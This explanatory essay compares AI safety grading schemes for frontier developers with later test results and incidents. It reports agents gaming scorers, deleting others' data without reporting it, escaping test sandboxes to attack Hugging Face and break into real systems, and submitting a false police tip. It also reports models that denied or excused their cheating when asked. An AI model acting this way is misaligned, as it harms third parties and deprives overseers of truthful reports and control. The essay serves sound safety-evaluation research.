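The most detailed set of grades is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it published the fourth edition in July. This edition covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains:

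- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): the safety tests that a company has run or let outsiders run on its main model
- **Current harms** (9): results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, along with privacy, military use and reported incidents
- **Safety frameworks** (4): the company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks
- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities
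- **Governance and accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- **Information sharing** (10): what the company publishes, which voluntary codes it has signed and how it responds to proposed laws

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent a survey to all nine companies, and five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

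Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could treat a company's military work as decisive while another largely ignored it. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. The scale follows American school grades, with 4.3 for an A+, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F.

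| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
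| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Some of these differences are tiny. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, although the institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place. The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much such gaps mean. The SPICE trials of software assessment could report how often two teams agreed, but nobody outside the institute can calculate that for its reviewers.

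Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offsets its D+ for existential safety. The information-sharing indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could earn credit for either without changing how it builds or tests a model.

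### Where disclosure and practice differ

The Future of Life Institute can't independently verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation. Companies also decide what to disclose, so reviewers can't easily tell a company that tests poorly from one that tests well and keeps the results private. The institute doesn't grade some important practices, such as spending on security against model theft. It acknowledges that it may also undervalue safety culture.

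This makes changes in the grades hard to interpret. xAI fell from a D in the previous edition to an F, but this was also the first time it did not return the survey. Reviewers also criticised it for serious reported harms, so the drop is probably not entirely due to the missing survey. The new edition added two indicators, on incidents and military use, which could have changed some companies' grades even if their practices stayed the same.

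Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Chinese rules already require some developers to file details of their algorithms and pass security assessments before releasing a product. A Chinese company may therefore have less reason to write a voluntary framework, even if it runs comparable checks. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. It still recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek publish frameworks, and says their grades largely reflect the regulations they operate under rather than their own leadership on safety.

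Reviewers found some evidence that a company's conduct contradicted its documents. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but Meta had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely before outsiders finished testing it. No company had run a controlled experiment on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause serious harm.

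The domain grades also suggest that developers with better safety documents don't always have better results. Meta did better than Z.ai on both risk assessment, where Z.ai received an F, and frameworks, where Z.ai has published none. But Z.ai's C- for current harms was well above Meta's D-. This doesn't show that Z.ai's products are safer, because the current harms grade mixes test results, policies and incidents. The overall grade therefore combines domains on which two developers can rank in opposite orders.

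### Scoring promises line by line

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only what companies have promised. Its first ratings, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, were out of 5, and no company came close to the 4 it required for strong risk management. By July 2025 it was scoring 65 criteria from 0% to 100%, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

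*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the frameworks of 12 companies that agreed at the Seoul summit to publish one. It adapts its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some criteria carry more weight than others, but the four groups count equally.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it addresses moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% on one where it meets the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will pause development" scores higher than vague wording such as "we may consider pausing development". Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasons and advice on how to improve.

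Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The study also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best framework on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | What a framework should contain | Best company | Median | Best practices combined |
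|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones and an account of how each could cause harm | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the company will accept, with measurable thresholds | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who makes decisions and who checks them | 49% | 20% | 75% |
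| Overall | | 34% | 18% | 54% |

The combined score of 54% is three times the median. (The study's abstract gives 51%, apparently because it uses the best single company's 28% for risk analysis instead of the combined 39%.) The result makes it harder for a company to argue that better commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor has already made each of them. But adopting all of them could cost much more than adopting any one.

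The largest gap is in governance, where companies could copy established arrangements from other industries. Only Anthropic described a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

Stelling and colleagues checked one another's scores and discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how closely a second team working separately would agree with them. Unlike the Index, the study includes enough detail for outsiders to rescore the frameworks. SaferAI helped to write the G42 framework, which came third, so that result needs particular care.

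Percentages from different schemes also aren't comparable. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind's safety policies 75% and Meta's 48%, before Google DeepMind had published a framework. In SaferAI's study, both companies scored about 20%. The two teams marked different documents against different standards, so the lower scores aren't evidence that either company had become less careful.

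The study's more basic limitation is that a company can do more than it promises in its framework, or can run a promised process badly or not at all. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2026 version drops this commitment without lowering any existing safeguard. A score based on promises should fall after such a change, even though the models' current protections are no worse. The lost promise might still matter a great deal in a future emergency. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the 34% applies to an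 older set of commitments.

### A staged model for organisations that use AI

CMMI AIM, short for AI Maturity, keeps CMMI's levels and independent appraisals. CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* gives a planned launch date of July 2026 and describes the model as suitable for organisations that develop, buy, integrate or use AI. A bank that installs a chatbot could therefore seek a level, as could an AI developer.

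The model applies all 31 CMMI practice areas to AI and groups the material into eight domains: safety, data, development, people, security, services, suppliers and virtual work. ISACA, which owns the CMMI Institute, describes the safety domain in one line, as reducing the severity and likelihood of AI-related harm. That line states only a purpose, which an appraiser couldn't check a company against. A buyer can't tell from it, for example, whether a level 3 company must test for dangerous capabilities or stop a release if a test goes badly.

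ISACA names IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation as organisations evaluated in the pilot programme. Neither the AI Safety Index nor SaferAI's study covers any of them, so the pilot provides no maturity level to compare with a frontier developer's incidents. IBM Consulting also sponsored the group that wrote the AI material, so it is a less independent test case than an ordinary customer.

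CMMI's AI maturity model has an advantage over the Index because its appraisers can examine an organisation's work, while the Index's reviewers rely mostly on public evidence. However, the model's marketing is mainly about business results. The CMMI Institute promises growth, competitive advantage and a better return on AI spending, and ISACA refers to "decades of proven results" for CMMI in general. CMMI's software practices may reduce defects, but its AI practices are new, and nobody has yet compared organisations' maturity levels in these practices with their AI incidents.

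### Levels for the audit instead of the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fourth scheme. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, rather than how mature a company's safety practice is. At higher levels, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
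|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Already, in early pilots |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some access to a model's internals, decision records and interviews with staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
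| 3. High | Several years | Full access to models, with authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, and weaknesses unknown to the whole industry | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little, since the level aims to rule out significant deception | Possibly late 2027 |

A high assurance level means that the auditors' conclusions are well supported, whether or not they favour the company. Auditors could spend three years inside a company and conclude, with high assurance, that its safeguards are poor. Another company might receive a favourable report at level 1 because auditors with three weeks and limited access found nothing wrong. Ranking the two by assurance level would put the company with known problems first.

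CMM buyers could learn little from a rating about how thoroughly anyone had checked. Used properly, the levels would help with this problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example after a major change to a model, which is stricter than giving a certificate a fixed expiry date.

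The assurance level would be useful alongside the rating in a test of predictive validity. Researchers could check whether developers with favourable findings at level 2 go on to have fewer incidents than developers with equally favourable findings at level 1. The level 2 group should have fewer if auditors catch more problems at that level. Brundage and colleagues base their case mainly on auditing in other industries and have no data on incidents by assurance level for AI.

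### What goes into each rating

Some organisations test a company's models instead of assessing its policies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it would cost an attacker to reliably get past the safeguards of four leading models and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. These schemes measure behaviour directly, but they rate individual models, and a company's models may get very different results.

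| Scheme | Type of rating | What it scores | What its authors offer as evidence that it forecasts incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues' rubric | Letter for each criterion | Promises, plus practice if auditors apply it | None in advance; graders must judge the evidence for each framework |
| Future of Life Institute's Index | Letter for the company | Promises, documents, reported practice and model behaviour | No comparison of earlier grades with later incidents |
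| Stelling and colleagues' study | Percentage for the framework | Promises | An explicit assumption that better frameworks reduce risk |
| CMMI AIM | Staged model | Practice that appraisers examine | CMMI's general record, and feedback from pilot users |
| Brundage and colleagues' levels | Ordered levels for an audit | The depth of the audit | Not designed as a forecast |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Test results for a model | Model behaviour | Direct measurements in tests, which may differ from real use |

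The Index is the hardest to classify because it uses every kind of evidence. Its reviewers also consider past incidents, so the overall grade is partly a record of outcomes. Researchers forecasting incidents would do better to use the separate domain grades, excluding the one for current harms.

The schemes share people and evidence, so they are not fully independent. SaferAI supplied the indicators for the Index's safety frameworks domain and shared its underlying evidence. Two of the SaferAI researchers, one of the Index's reviewers and a co-author of the 2024 rubric also helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*. This overlap is understandable in a small field, and the Index's reviewers did their own scoring. Both the Index and SaferAI rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two teams had chosen their questions and evidence separately.

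### The case for grading without forecasts

Defenders of the grades also give reasons other than prediction. Alaga and colleagues hoped that public grades, if seen as fair, would lead companies to compete for the best framework in a "race to the top". They also wanted to help protect the public from companies that exaggerate their safety efforts. Regulators might eventually have to judge frameworks too, and could learn how from early attempts at grading.

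Stelling and colleagues add that detailed scores show a company exactly what to fix, and that repeated scoring reveals when it weakens a commitment. Investors and business customers can also use the scores to assess their own exposure. Grades can serve these purposes even if they don't predict incidents. For example, it is useful to know that a company has never said who can stop a dangerous release, whether or not it has had an accident.

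The evidence that public grading pressures companies to improve is mixed. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. According to the Future of Life Institute, major newspapers covered earlier editions of the Index, so the companies had some reason to care about their grades. But between the last two editions, only Meta's overall grade rose, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

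Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause, even while the Index was grading them. They might have retreated further without the grades, but there is no comparison group of ungraded frontier developers to test this. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks. The institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, which could explain much of that improvement.

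Pressure to score well can also lead companies to raise their scores without becoming safer. The institute's website lists ways for companies to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice is substantial, such as telling xAI to build a proper safety team, but a company can publish a whistleblower policy far more easily than it can make staff feel safe using it. Bill Curtis saw software firms prepare for the assessors' questions in much the same way.

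Laws may also discourage the firm commitments that earn high grades. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to replace "will" with "may". SaferAI would then lower the company's score, even if the engineers' work had not changed. If the company left the firm commitments in place but ignored them, its score would stay high until a grader checked whether it had followed them.

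## AI safety grades compared with incidents and tests

None of the rating schemes described so far includes a comparison of its grades with later outcomes. Evidence on whether AI safety measures in general prevent harm is also limited. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that it is often uncertain how well current measures work, partly because the pace of development makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them.

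Anyone can still compare the July 2026 grades in the AI Safety Index with the tests and incidents of the following months. This is a rough first comparison and can't yet settle whether the grades predict anything.

### Which incidents can test a grade

The July grades already reflect some past incidents, because a bad record on the new indicator for major incidents can lower a company's grade. According to the Future of Life Institute, this indicator covers publicly reported cases in which a company's AI products did serious harm or could have, and how the company responded. Only incidents after 3 June 2026, when reviewers received their evidence, can therefore be used to test whether the grades predict incidents.

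In the information-sharing domain, reviewers consider a company's record of reporting serious incidents to governments and peers, so a company that publishes a failure may lose marks in one domain and gain them in another. A researcher who counts published incidents will find more at companies that publish readily, and that readiness has already helped their grades.

Some incidents are also discovered long after they happen. In August 2026, Anthropic found that one of its models had broken into a real system in January. The Index's reviewers couldn't have known about this when they graded the company in July, so the incident is an independent check on whether the grade reflected how safe the company was at the time. It can't show whether the grade predicts incidents, because the break-in came first.

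The small number of companies is a bigger obstacle. A researcher would probably rank the companies by grade and by incident rate, then calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two orders match perfectly. With nine companies, ρ must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

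If seven of the nine companies had the same rank for incident rate as for grade, and only Anthropic (first by grade) and Alibaba Cloud (sixth) swapped places, Σd² would be 50 and Spearman's ρ would be 0.58, which is not significant. A study of nine companies would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about one time in five.

Repeating the comparison every year would help less than it seems to, because it would cover the same nine companies each time. If most of them had no major incident, the companies without one could not be ranked against each other by incident rate.

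### Cheating tests after the July grades

Test results are easier to compare than incidents because testers give every model the same tasks and know how many times they ran them. Gray Swan, the safety testing company, published results in December 2026 on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

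| Company and July 2026 grade | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| OpenAI, C | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind, C | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI, F | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The grades match the test results fairly well if each company is represented by its best model in the table. xAI has the worst grade and the worst result, and the only mismatch is that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places, which gives a ρ of 0.8. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google instead, Google drops to last and ρ falls to 0.6. Neither figure is strong evidence. With four companies, a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in 12, so no result could pass the two-sided test.

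Models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies. Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a gap of 55 percentage points, which is wider than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. A single grade for Google can't predict both results. Anthropic's two Opus models also differ more than threefold.

A company-wide rate would depend on how much people use each model. If 90% of the work ran on Gemini 4 Neon and 10% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents running on these two models would cheat about 13% of the time. With the shares reversed, they would cheat 57% of the time. Google would rank third of the four companies in the first case and probably last in the second, even though its models and safety policy would be the same in both.

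The order at the top of the table is also less certain than it looks. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% also has a margin of error.

An earlier set of tests ranked OpenAI and Anthropic in the opposite order. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports figures from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body that tested models on hacking exercises. The institute ran each model 475 times. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. If the runs were independent, the difference between Opus 4.7 and the OpenAI model that cheated least could easily be due to chance, but the difference between Opus 4.7 and the one that cheated most probably isn't.

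The two testers used different tasks and different generations of models, so their results don't contradict each other, but whether OpenAI's models cheat less than Anthropic's may depend on the test. The ranking also changes for other hazards. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. One could probably find a benchmark to support either conclusion about whether the Index works.

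All of these failures occurred in tests rather than in real use. When an agent deletes a file in a test environment, nobody loses data. The tests may still indicate real danger, because an agent that ignores a boundary to get a better score might do the same with a customer's data. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But nobody has shown that a company whose models cheat half as often will have half as many incidents.

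### Incidents at the companies with the best grades

In July 2026, cheating in a test turned into a real incident. OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal writes that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the benchmark's scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

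This led Anthropic to check its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player hunts for a hidden piece of data. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the exercises connected to the internet.

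More cases followed over the next ten weeks.

| Incident | Who made it public, and when | Known amount of activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | About 1,200 agents |
| Three Claude models break into three organisations' systems | Anthropic, 30 July | About 141,000 runs reviewed |
| Claude Mythos 5 goes beyond the limits of a British government test and affects real people and organisations | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | 9 of 43 runs |
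| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a real system in January | Anthropic, 9 September | About 481 million transcripts searched |
| Claude models take unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip to police | Anthropic, 9 October | Not stated |

The two companies with the best grades in the Index have the most entries in this table, but that doesn't show they are the most dangerous. As with Edmondson's nursing units, a high count may partly reflect fuller reporting. Four of the five entries became public at least partly because the developer itself published something. A company that never searched its logs could have had the same failures and no recorded incidents.

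The January incident shows that an incident count depends on how thoroughly a company searches. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Without METR's review, the published count might have stayed at three. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The company found no further cases of similar severity.

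The incident rate depends heavily on which activity is counted. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a rate of one in 47,000. Four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. The 141,000 runs were hacking exercises in which Anthropic thought the model might have had internet access, while the 481 million transcripts include a large amount of ordinary training and testing in which a break-in was unlikely. If two companies chose their denominators differently, their rates could not be meaningfully compared.

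The British test had a far higher rate, at 21% of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, as was their normal practice at the time, and that the safeguards used in generally released models were off. Because the rate describes what Mythos 5 did under those conditions, it would badly overstate the risk to an ordinary customer. The model's behavior was still a failure, because it affected people who had nothing to do with the test.

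### A false tip to the police

The October disclosures were less serious but easier to picture. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
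- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

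Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police didn't know about the tip until the company told them the following week. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, so no detective had spent time on it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

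This case shows both weaknesses and strengths in the safety practice that earned Anthropic a C+. The company had given a model access to real websites with incomplete instructions, and its monitoring took ten weeks to notice the problem. A company with excellent safety practice would have prevented this or caught it sooner. But Anthropic searched for such cases and published them. Because the tip never reached a detective, outsiders would probably never have found out otherwise. The company also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until its monitoring could reliably catch this behaviour.

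Publication has limits as evidence, however. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail than it otherwise would have. These precautions are reasonable, but they mean outsiders must rely on the company's own judgement of how serious the cases were.

Asking models whether they cheated can't replace searching logs, because an incident count based on their own reports would miss many cases. In experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted it, they often said that the rules allowed it.

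### What a quiet record shows

A company that has had no disasters also does not necessarily have good safety practice.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

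If today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one is very weak evidence about a company's safety practice. Suppose a careful company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The careless company is ten times as dangerous, but it will avoid a catastrophe in a given year 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the careful company, so their records will almost certainly look the same.

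More capable models might raise those chances to 1% and 10%. Even then, seven years without an incident would be only about twice as likely at the careful company as at the careless one, and both would have replaced their models many times by then.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. Examples missing from the public version of the risk report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. The Index's reviewers rely mostly on public evidence, so they could have overestimated monitoring at any company they graded.

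Reassurance based on limited capability may also be temporary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR had much more access this time. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

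Comparisons between developers therefore have to account for capability, much as comparisons between factories have to account for the type of work. A company with weak models and an F might cause no serious harm because its models can't do much, while a company with the strongest models and a C+ might have more incidents even if it manages each risk better. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies for the July edition, so an autumn with few incidents at DeepSeek would be poor evidence that its F was wrong.

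### Incident databases and reporting laws

Companies disclose incidents too unevenly for a fair comparison, so a researcher would need a third party's data covering all of them. Several public collections exist. The AI Incident Database, which editors compile largely from news reports, lists an alleged developer and an alleged deployer for each case. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles from around the world.

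A safety grade applies to a model's developer, but many harms depend on what a customer did with the model. The Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. When reporters asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in one such strike, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. A count of incidents by developer is unlikely to be accurate if developers don't know whether their models were involved.

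Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, drawn from complaints that users posted on public sites. An AI system labels each report by type and severity, and nobody has verified the events. About 41% of the reports involved no real damage, and 121 (3.4%) described irreversible or critical harm.

A collection like this helps show what goes wrong. For example, 622 of the reports involved destructive actions and 237 involved unauthorised access. The collection can't be used to rank companies, because the published totals don't include how much people used each agent. Programmers will also be over-represented, because they are more likely than most people to post on the sites it searches.

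News-based databases also don't adjust for how much each product is used, and they overrepresent famous companies because journalists write more about them. Widely used products also tend to attract more lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. Without knowing how many vulnerable people use each chatbot, we can't use the number of claims to judge which is more dangerous. The institute warns that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the true harm.

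Mandatory reporting could fix part of this by making every large developer report the same kinds of events. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both include such requirements, although companies choose whether to sign the code.

| Source | What it counts | Why it can't yet rank developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near misses, mostly from news reports | Uneven news coverage, and no figures for use |
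| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards that software finds in the news | The same |
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | Users' complaints about AI agents | Unverified, and no figures for use |
| California's SB 53 | Rare, extreme events, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | The state publishes only anonymous totals |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of infrastructure and serious security breaches | Developers report to regulators, who don't have to publish the reports |

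California's reporting threshold is very high. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not qualify because it injured nobody, and the break-ins during hacking exercises probably wouldn't either. A researcher relying on these reports alone might see no incidents at any of the nine companies for years.

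The state's emergency services office receives the reports and must publish a yearly summary from 2027, with the companies' names removed. People will then be able to see whether serious incidents are becoming more common across the industry. To test whether safety grades predict incidents, though, researchers would need the companies' names and the number of conversations or agent sessions that each incident count covers. Regulators could share both with vetted researchers in confidence.
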